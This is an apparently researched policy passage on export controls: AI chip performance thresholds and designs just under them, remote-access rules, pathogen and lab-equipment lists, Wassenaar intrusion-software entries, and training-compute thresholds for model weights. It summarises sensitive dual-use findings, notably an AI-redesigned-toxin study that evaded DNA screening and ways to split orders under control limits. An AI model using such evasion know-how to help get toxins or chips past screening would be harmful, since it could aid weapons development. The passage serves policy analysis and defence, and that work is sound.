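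The second parameter, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The 2023 rewrite combined the two parameters in four tests, and a chip that meets any of them falls under the entry:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
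| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Paragraph b covers weaker chips, some of which an exporter can ship after notifying the government instead of applying for a full licence. The published speeds of three Nvidia chips give these results:

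| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP | Die area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |

The A100 is 4 per cent over the limit of 4,800, and the H100 is more than three times over it. The H20 does not trigger any of the four tests, as its designers intended.

### Chips designed under the limit

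Under the October 2022 version of the entry, a chip needed a licence only if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so slow connections make a cluster less efficient. The A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s.

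Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market within about a month. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, keeping the H100's full arithmetic speed but cutting its connection speed from 900 to 400 GB/s. When an entry controls only chips that meet both of two conditions, a designer can avoid it by falling short on whichever one reduces performance less. Slower connections reduced training performance somewhat, but much less than a comparable cut in arithmetic speed would have.

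The October 2023 rewrite removed the connection speed criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The performance density test covers chips that are split to stay under the TPP limit. If the only limit had been a TPP of 4,800, a manufacturer could have cut an H100 into four chips of about 3,960 each, and a buyer could have recombined them in a server. Each chip would still have a density of 19.4, so it would be controlled under the second test in paragraph a.

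Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. It used the H100's large die with most of the arithmetic units disabled, which cut the TPP to 15 per cent of the H100's and also lowered the density. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 in paragraph b, and its density of 2.9 is just under 3.2. Nvidia also made a slower version of its best gaming card, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,280 and needed a licence under the rewritten rules. The version sold in China, the 4090 D, has a TPP of about 4,700.

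Nvidia had to give up more performance to stay under the limit this time, which made the H20 a poor chip for training. But the rule didn't restrict memory speed or connections between chips. The H20 kept the H100's 900 GB/s connections and had faster memory, at 4,000 GB/s compared with the H100's 3,350 GB/s.

Memory speed matters most for inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. A language model writes one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights take up 70 GB and the chip serves a single user:

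- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second

By this calculation, a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP generates text faster than the H100. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the model's weights for several users, and arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. Inference now matters more for capability, because models that reason at length before answering generate many more tokens per question.

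In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or both combined. Officials had returned to measures that their predecessors rejected for computers, and they applied them through a notice to one company, without changing the control list entry. In July they reversed course and said they would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China a chip well below the best would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

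### The 2026 limit on sales to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

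The new TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 in the list entry. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the government appears to have set the limits to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above the limits.

Several conditions make it harder to design around these numbers. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the government published the rule, so a maker can't qualify by introducing a new model with a TPP of 20,999. The exporter has to explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, which guards against a data sheet that understates the chip's performance.

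The rule also limits quantity, which neither APP nor TPP does. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 200,000 of a chip, up to 100,000 can go to China and Macau. The cap applies to each product separately and grows with American sales, so it sets no fixed limit on China's total computing power.

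The easier review applies only to chips sent from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a subsidiary in another country, officials still presume they will deny the license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May that supplying a company headquartered in China has required a license since November 2023, wherever the company's offices are.

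### Renting chips in another country

An export control normally applies when an item crosses a border or changes hands. When a Chinese developer rents time on chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there and the developer receives only the results of its calculations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A developer could therefore rent chips that it would have needed a licence to buy.

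The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Officials decide case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, so the threshold in H100s is:

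12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 760 chips

The same threshold equals about 2,400 A100s. The rule adds together the TPP of "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing the customer's chips between linked sites. For example, two buildings with 500 H100s each provide 7.9 million TPP apiece, which is under the limit, but if they are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP requires a licence. The 2006 formula, by contrast, left out every server beyond the first on an ordinary network.

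The clause works better against an operator that splits up its own chips than against a customer that splits its rentals among operators. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies whose data centres share nothing. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because the sites would have to exchange data over slow connections. The slow connections would have much less effect on separate experiments, smaller models and inference.

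A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence once it provides computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The same rule removed an entry for AI model weights that had never been enforced.

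The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. Large Chinese internet companies run such systems on the same kinds of chips that train language models. An operator that rents chips to these companies therefore has to find out what they are running, because it can't determine this from a chip's specification.

Companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipment. The two sets of rules still don't match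 closely, because a Chinese company can rent 750 H100s without a licence but needs one to buy a single H100.

### What the numbers leave out

The remote-access threshold is a speed, and it doesn't limit how long the customer may use the chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, a customer just under the threshold, with 760 chips, could train a model on the scale of V3 in about 153 days without the data centre needing a licence. Newer models generally take more computing, so the threshold would delay a frontier model much longer. An annual limit in chip-hours would follow the amount of training more closely, but an exporter can count only the chips before a sale, because the hours haven't been used yet.

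DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limit on connections. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for communication, partly to cope with the slower connections. The restriction made training somewhat less efficient and required a good deal of programming work, but it did not prevent DeepSeek from building the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had released its first preview of o1 only four months earlier.

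Critics took this as evidence that the controls had failed. But the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence of the mistake in the first version of the entry than of what Chinese developers could do under the second. It does count against TPP as a measure of what a developer can achieve, because TPP is independent of software by design and much of DeepSeek's progress came from software.

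Smuggling also defeats the limit, and better parameters would not help, because a smuggled H100 is the same chip as a legal one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is right and the chips were all H100s, together they had about 185 times the computing power at which the remote-access rule applies. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

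Individual cases can be hard to prove. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it routed advanced chips to Chinese companies. It says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. According to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), Singapore opened an inquiry in February 2025 that covered possible false declarations about server purchases, and later found insufficient evidence of a crime by the company's then chief executive. Enforcement is harder with cloud companies because they have legitimate reasons to buy thousands of chips and let foreign customers use them.

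A designer can also hide a chip's speed from the factory that makes it. In 2024 investigators found dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, inside an AI processor from Huawei, which was under US sanctions. Since January 2025 a factory has had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under 3A090.a. One way to overcome the presumption was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which a manufacturer can estimate from the chip without relying on the designer's figures. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers from certain countries.

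### The case for slowing China down

Defenders of the chip controls say critics should judge them by whether they make training a given model slower and more expensive, since a limit on computing power can't permanently prevent a country with skilled engineers from doing it. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in technology and should now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Limits that rose with the market suited the old approach, but the new policy aims for a wider gap, so a limit that stays fixed while American chips improve is working as intended.

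Some of the best evidence for the defenders comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that efficient training methods make chips more valuable, because a developer with more chips can apply the same methods on a larger scale. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the remote-access rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

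Suppose one developer has ten times as many chips as another, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. The smaller developer must wait a little over three halvings, or about 27 months, for the requirement to fall to a tenth. It can shorten the wait by devoting a larger share of its chips to one model, copying published methods or training on the leader's outputs. The four months between the o1 preview and R1 suggest that such shortcuts can remove most of the delay, at least for one model. They help less with serving millions of users or running thousands of experiments at once, which depend more directly on the number of chips.

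The value of a delay depends partly on how the leading country uses the time and partly on how the control affects its competitors. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, joins 384 of the company's own Ascend processors and reportedly performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives each processor a TPP of about 12,500, well over the limit in 3A090 and nearly four-fifths of the H100's. In 2006 officials raised the limit on computers because comparable Chinese machines already existed, and Lutnick made a similar argument for selling the H20. Defenders of the controls reply that one fast Chinese chip doesn't mean a large supply. Because Huawei needs advanced factories to make its processors in quantity, these defenders also want to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

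## Pathogens, laboratory equipment and intrusion software on control lists

Governments control pathogens, laboratory equipment and intrusion software mostly by name and description, and use numbers mainly for the equipment. No single measurement, comparable to a missile's range or a chip's speed, separates a dangerous virus from a harmless one, or spyware from a security tool. Biological weapons and hacking are also two of the main risk domains in frontier safety frameworks.

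### Listing pathogens and toxins by name

The biological lists come from the Australia Group. Fifteen states founded it in 1985, after a UN investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war traced chemicals and equipment to several Western countries. The group extended its work to biological weapons in 1991. As Brockmann notes in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), it is the only one of the four regimes without Russia, and its members have agreed on list changes more consistently than members of the other three.

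The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 2 fungi and 22 toxins. It sets no minimum quantity, probably because anyone with a small live culture can grow more. The entries vary in scope. One covers every member of the Ebola virus genus, while the avian influenza entry covers only highly pathogenic strains. One bacterium needs a licence only if it makes a particular toxin, so laboratories can still exchange its other strains for food testing. Vaccines are exempt, and so are approved medicines made from botulinum toxin.

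Under the Australia Group's published criteria, members considering a new entry ask whether anyone has used or sought the item for weapons, how great its potential as a weapon is, whether a control would hinder a weapons programme and whether officials could enforce it. The bacterium that causes tetanus is on a separate warning list. Weapons programmes have acquired it in the past, but it is found everywhere. Members also removed cholera toxin from the control lists in 2022 and one virus in March 2026.

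Controls that list agents by name are easy to check. An exporter knows whether a vial contains anthrax, and can't get it under a limit by making it slightly weaker. But members can only list agents they know about. Saxitoxin was already on the list, but its entry did not cover neosaxitoxin, a chemically related nerve toxin that causes very similar symptoms. Members later agreed to add neosaxitoxin, and the United States made the change in its own rules in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

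The list has two provisions for altered organisms. It covers a named agent whether it is "natural, enhanced, modified and/or de novo synthesized", so building a listed virus from ordered DNA doesn't avoid the control. It also covers genetic elements, meaning pieces of genetic material such as a single gene, with a different test for each type of source:

- For a listed virus, any gene specific to it needs a licence.
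- For a listed bacterium or fungus, a gene specific to it needs a licence only if it is a significant hazard in itself or "could endow or enhance pathogenicity".
- For a listed toxin, any genetic element that codes for the toxin or a part of it needs a licence.

The test for bacteria and fungi comes closest to a capability threshold. A gene meets it if inserting the gene into another organism would probably make that organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death. The test has no numerical cutoff, so an exporter needs a biologist's judgement to apply it. It also covers only genes from listed organisms, so a gene from an unlisted bacterium could have the same effect and not need a licence, unless a catch-all control applies.

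### Limits on laboratory equipment

Most laboratory equipment is harmless in itself, so here the members do use size and performance. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes these limits:

| Equipment | Limit |
|---|---|
| Fermenters, which grow cells or microbes | 20 litres or more |
| Freeze-dryers that can be sterilised | From 10 kg to just under 1,000 kg of ice in 24 hours |
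| Peptide synthesisers, which make short protein chains | 1 millimole or more |
| Nucleic acid synthesisers, which make DNA or RNA | Sequences longer than 500 bases |
| Complete containment laboratories | World Health Organization criteria for biosafety level 3 or 4 |

The freeze-dryer entry has both a lower and an upper limit, presumably to leave out large industrial machines. Vaccine and drug makers also use most of this equipment, and a 20-litre fermenter works the same way for them as for a weapons programme. The limits therefore do little more than determine which sales need official review.

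Buyers can avoid a volume limit by using several smaller vessels. Five 19-litre fermenters hold 95 litres in total, and none is on the list. The members are aware of this, so they advise governments to warn manufacturers about smaller fermenters, "with special emphasis on aggregate orders" and on designs for combined systems. The peptide entry deals with the same problem more directly. It rates a machine by the largest reaction vessel that fits it, and adds the vessels together if the machine makes several peptides in parallel, so a seller can't get under the limit by supplying the machine with a small vessel.

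Control lists have tightened the limit on nucleic acid synthesisers, whereas they mostly relaxed processor limits as computers improved. In November 2022 the Australia Group's entry covered machines that made sequences longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent. The current entry starts at 500 bases and has no error condition. Better synthesisers may become as common as fast computers, but they let a user make genetic material without buying it from a company that checks orders.

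### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Most laboratories order long DNA sequences from commercial suppliers instead of making them. Many suppliers first use screening software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms. This screening is separate from export licensing, but it depends on the same kind of list. The US government's main domestic list, the Select Agents and Toxins List, has only 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, and suppliers also use export control lists for international orders. These lists contain the names of organisms and toxins, so someone has to work out which sequences belong to each name. An industry consortium began that work, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

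In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues that tested DNA screening software against proteins redesigned with AI. The team used open-source protein design programs to change much of the sequence of 72 legally controlled proteins, including ricin, while trying to preserve each protein's shape and the parts that make it harmful. They then ran the DNA sequences for more than 75,000 variants through screening tools that suppliers use, without making any of the proteins.

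The tools often detected the natural toxins but missed many of the rewritten ones. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants, and that detection of some ricin variants fell to zero. After most of the vendors updated their software, average detection rose to 72 per cent, and the tools detected nearly all of the designs rated most hazardous. The typical improvement may have been smaller than these figures suggest, because the 23 per cent is for a single tool while the 72 per cent is an average.

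The remaining 28 per cent is also less alarming than it looks, because missing a rewritten toxin matters little if the toxin no longer works. The team could only predict by computer which variants would still work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. Another team has since tested the method on harmless proteins. Its results suggest that the design programs it tried can't reliably change a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping the protein working.

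In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) checked whether a buyer could defeat the updated tools by ordering the redesigned genes in pieces. Two of the four tools still worked well on short fragments. The third missed too many dangerous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

All these tools use similarity to a known sequence as a proxy for what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes how this leads software to flag harmless genes because they come from a regulated organism and to clear hazardous ones that resemble nothing on the list. False alarms matter because malicious orders are rare. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of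 them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Its staff must review about 1,000 orders to find the malicious one. If the supplier widens the definition of "similar" to catch redesigned toxins and the false alarm rate rises to 3 per cent, staff must review about 3,000.

Horvitz wants screening to depend on "what the sequence does, not just how it looks". Wittmann and colleagues agree that such screening will become necessary if AI can design working toxins that barely resemble natural ones, but they know of no function-based tool that suppliers could use today. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative would put safeguards in the design programs themselves. But CSIS reports that after the developers of Evo, an AI model that designs genetic sequences, left harmful viral data out of its training, users were able to train the model further on such data.

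Export lists have a similar gap. The Australia Group's list covers "modified" ricin, but it doesn't define how much a designer can change the protein before it stops being ricin. A court could decide that a variant with the same shape and effect is still the listed toxin. That conclusion would be harder to reach for a new protein that kills in a different way, or for the harmful constructs described in *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, which need not contain any pathogen sequence.

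### Wassenaar's intrusion software entries

In cybersecurity, governments tried to define the dangerous item by what it does instead of by name. Companies such as Gamma, which sold the spyware FinFisher, were supplying police and intelligence agencies with software for secretly entering phones and computers, and human rights groups had documented its use against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on such products and on systems for monitoring traffic across national internet networks.

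The new entries depend on a definition of "intrusion software". To meet it, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract data, change data, or alter the normal running of another program so that the other program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes some ordinary tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

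The members controlled the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. The entry was meant to cover a spyware company's sale of the console that its customer uses to infect phones and command them. If the members had also controlled the malicious program, which ends up on victims' devices, a victim might have needed a licence to send a copy to an antivirus company abroad. Negotiators told Just Security that they did not want to control the exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) or malware that researchers use.

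But companies also hire security experts to break into their own networks to find weak points. These testers use software that generates exploits and commands the computers it has entered, much as a spyware console does. Testing differs from spying because the computer's owner has agreed to it, but the software is the same. The members had also controlled technology for developing intrusion software, so some of the knowledge needed to write malware required a licence, although the finished malware did not.

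Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traces the problem to defining a dangerous technology without considering intent. Export officials like this approach because they can inspect a product but can't observe what a buyer intends. Bratus, a computer scientist, argues that it fails for software and calls the definition "pseudo-technical". A missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km has few innocent uses, but security professionals routinely defeat computers' protective measures as part of their work.

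### The US draft of 2015 and the exemptions that followed

Many countries adopted the entries quickly because their laws incorporate Wassenaar changes almost automatically. The United States had to write its own rule. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The draft also included a presumption of denial for products containing zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

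*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) recounts the loud protest against the draft. Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish only after the maker has fixed it. The draft exempted published research but not these private reports, so a researcher might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw, but not to publish it where attackers could read it. An international security company could have needed licences for its own staff to discuss a flaw with each other.

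Some critics wanted to keep the controls but narrow them. In joint comments with other groups, the digital rights organisation EFF (2015) described abuses that exported surveillance tools had made possible and suggested changes to the draft that would spare research and testing tools. The US government dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the members exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. The exemptions cover people who exchange information about a flaw or an attack with those responsible for fixing it. The software entry still covers products that generate or deliver intrusion software, but the members narrowed its wording on operating and communicating with such software to "command and control" and exempted ordinary software updates. The UK government's list defines both exempt activities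 by their purpose, which is to resolve the flaw or deal with the incident. The exemptions therefore depend partly on intent, which the 2013 definition had avoided.

The United States adopted the revised entries in a rule published in October 2021, almost eight years after Wassenaar first agreed on them. The rule created an exception that lets companies export these products to most customers without applying for a licence. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries, and it mostly excludes government customers in a larger group of states that includes China and Russia. It also doesn't apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer without the owner's permission. Wassenaar's technical description still determines which products the rule covers, but whether an export needs a licence application depends mostly on the buyer and the use.

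### Effects on spyware sales

It is hard to tell whether the entries have reduced the trade in spyware. Governments publish little about the licences they refuse, and nobody can count the sales that companies never attempted. The best evidence comes from a few companies.

In July 2015, a hacker leaked a large number of internal documents from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which showed sales to governments with poor human rights records. The control-list entries for intrusion software already applied in the EU and gave Italian officials the power to stop the sales. Italy had instead given the company a general authorisation covering many countries, and officials withdrew it only in 2016, after the leak had embarrassed them.

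The entries led to a criminal case in Germany, where prosecutors in 2023 charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The business had closed the year before, after prosecutors tried to seize its assets. Other companies took over the market. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware abroad with licences from Israel's defence ministry. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member, but it follows its dual-use list. Researchers later found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

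A list entry only requires a government to decide whether to allow a sale, and a government that wants the sale can approve it. Later measures have concentrated on buyers and sellers. Two from 2021 do not require officials to decide what counts as intrusion software. The EU added a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance products that a customer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and in November the United States restricted American exports of any product to NSO.

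### Published knowledge and answers from AI models

Control lists cover knowledge as well as objects. The Australia Group defines "technology" as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This includes plans, formulae and manuals, as well as "technical assistance" such as training, consulting and spoken advice. Emailing such information to another country counts as an export. The EU added algorithms to its examples of technical data in 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. Brockmann argues that concern about chemical and biological weapons has moved towards these transfers of know-how, which often happen through scientific cooperation and involve no shipment that customs could inspect.

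The lists make two large exceptions. Information is "in the public domain", and exempt from control, if someone has made it available without restrictions on sharing it, even if it is copyrighted. "Basic scientific research" is exempt if its main purpose is to learn about fundamental principles, with no specific practical aim. These exceptions protect open science, and requiring a licence for information that is already public would not stop people from reading it.

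The line between basic and practical research can be disputed. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing his work on how bird flu might spread between mammals. He considered the work basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the work counted as basic research.

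The public-domain exception also depends on how people share information, not on how dangerous it is. A non-profit organisation decides who can see the restricted data from the *Science* study, so the data doesn't fit the definition of public-domain information, though it would if it had been posted for everyone. The open-source programs used to rewrite the toxins do fit the definition. The Australia Group's only software control in biology is tied to nucleic acid synthesisers, and it exempts public-domain software anyway.

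An AI model's answer could be "technology" under these rules, because the definitions concern the content of the information and don't require a human to supply it. A consultant in London who emailed a foreign client specific instructions for producing a listed toxin would need a licence, and a chatbot that sent the same instructions from a London server would be transmitting the same information. The developer's best defence would be that the model learned everything from public sources. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and the definition doesn't settle whether instructions assembled from public facts count as public. The exception for public information assumes that such information gives a buyer little extra help. Uplift trials in biology try to measure how much extra help AI models give.

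Even if the lists control some answers, they would miss others that are just as dangerous. Technology controls in biology apply to information about listed agents and equipment, so they don't cover advice about an unlisted agent. The intrusion software entry covers products "specially designed" for the purpose, which a general coding model isn't, however good it is at writing exploits. AI companies' cyber evaluations instead test what a model can do, whatever its developer designed it for. The controls also apply only to exports, and whether a foreigner's use of a model inside the country counts as one came into dispute when the US government issued its order on two Claude models in June 2026.

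Licensing would also be difficult in practice. An exporter normally classifies an item before sending it, but a chatbot answers questions within seconds. A developer could apply for a licence covering a known customer or filter out answers that might need one. The filter would have to detect controlled information without any record of why the user had asked, so it would have the same problem with intent as the 2013 software definition.

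The Australia Group's members discussed AI at their June 2026 meeting and noted its benefits and risks, but the group's account of the meeting does not mention any new entry for AI (Australia Group, 2026). According to Brockmann, such caution arises because a list entry needs stable technical characteristics, and those of a new technology are still changing. Many governments therefore prefer to brief the companies and researchers involved, and to use catch-all controls when they are concerned about a particular customer.

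## Training compute as a threshold for AI models

The chip rules limit how fast a developer's hardware can calculate. Regulators can also set thresholds for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers owe safety duties. For 22 months, entry 4E091 on the US control list also used it to decide which models needed an export licence. This was the only entry on any control list written for model weights. Officials removed it on 19 November 2026 without ever having enforced it.

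### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of training text, the computer first runs the text forward through the model to get a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

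training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The technical notes in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the US list, derived the same formula for a model with a single layer. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 38 per cent of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

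When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those, because the rest add no operations. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

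In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) describes this architecture-based method alongside a hardware-based one, which multiplies the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations at their peak speed of 989 trillion a second. The architecture-based estimate therefore implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak, which is plausible for a large run. An auditor with the electricity and rental bills could use the hardware-based method to check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

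An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. Both thresholds therefore exclude almost every university laboratory and small company.

### Entry 4E091

The 10²⁶ figure first appeared in US policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models above it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing of AI chips with the new entry for models.

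Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The "E" in the entry number classes them as technology, a category that also includes blueprints and manuals. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world, and officials would refuse by default unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, according to the text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Recipients headquartered in those countries could mostly receive the weights under an exception.

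The rule also applied to models trained abroad if the data centre used controlled American chips. It included a warning that American cloud companies should question customers from outside the listed countries who rented chips to train such a model. The rule controlled the model's weights but not its answers. Approved data centres could sell access to a model over the internet, as long as any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months went through a narrow, reviewed interface.

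Three exclusions narrowed the entry. The first covered published weights, under the usual exception for public information. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights, even though this would make them available to buyers whom officials would have refused.

A second exclusion covered models derived from published weights, unless the further training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Without this limit, a company could have started from published weights, done most of the training itself and still qualified for the exclusion.

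The last exclusion, for foreign availability, was meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Officials would determine how many operations the best published methods would need to match the leading open model on widely used benchmarks, and any closed model trained with fewer was exempt. If the answer was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even if its developer's secret methods had made it better than every open model. The threshold could rise as open models improved, but it couldn't fall when training methods became more efficient, so an exempt model wouldn't later come under control.

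An exporter couldn't easily work out this figure alone. It could rely on guidance from the bureau, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had published any. Otherwise it had to ask the bureau to classify the model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the entry stayed on the list. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the department was acting as though it had already rescinded the rule, which was still legally in effect. GAO concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the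 department should have submitted to Congress.

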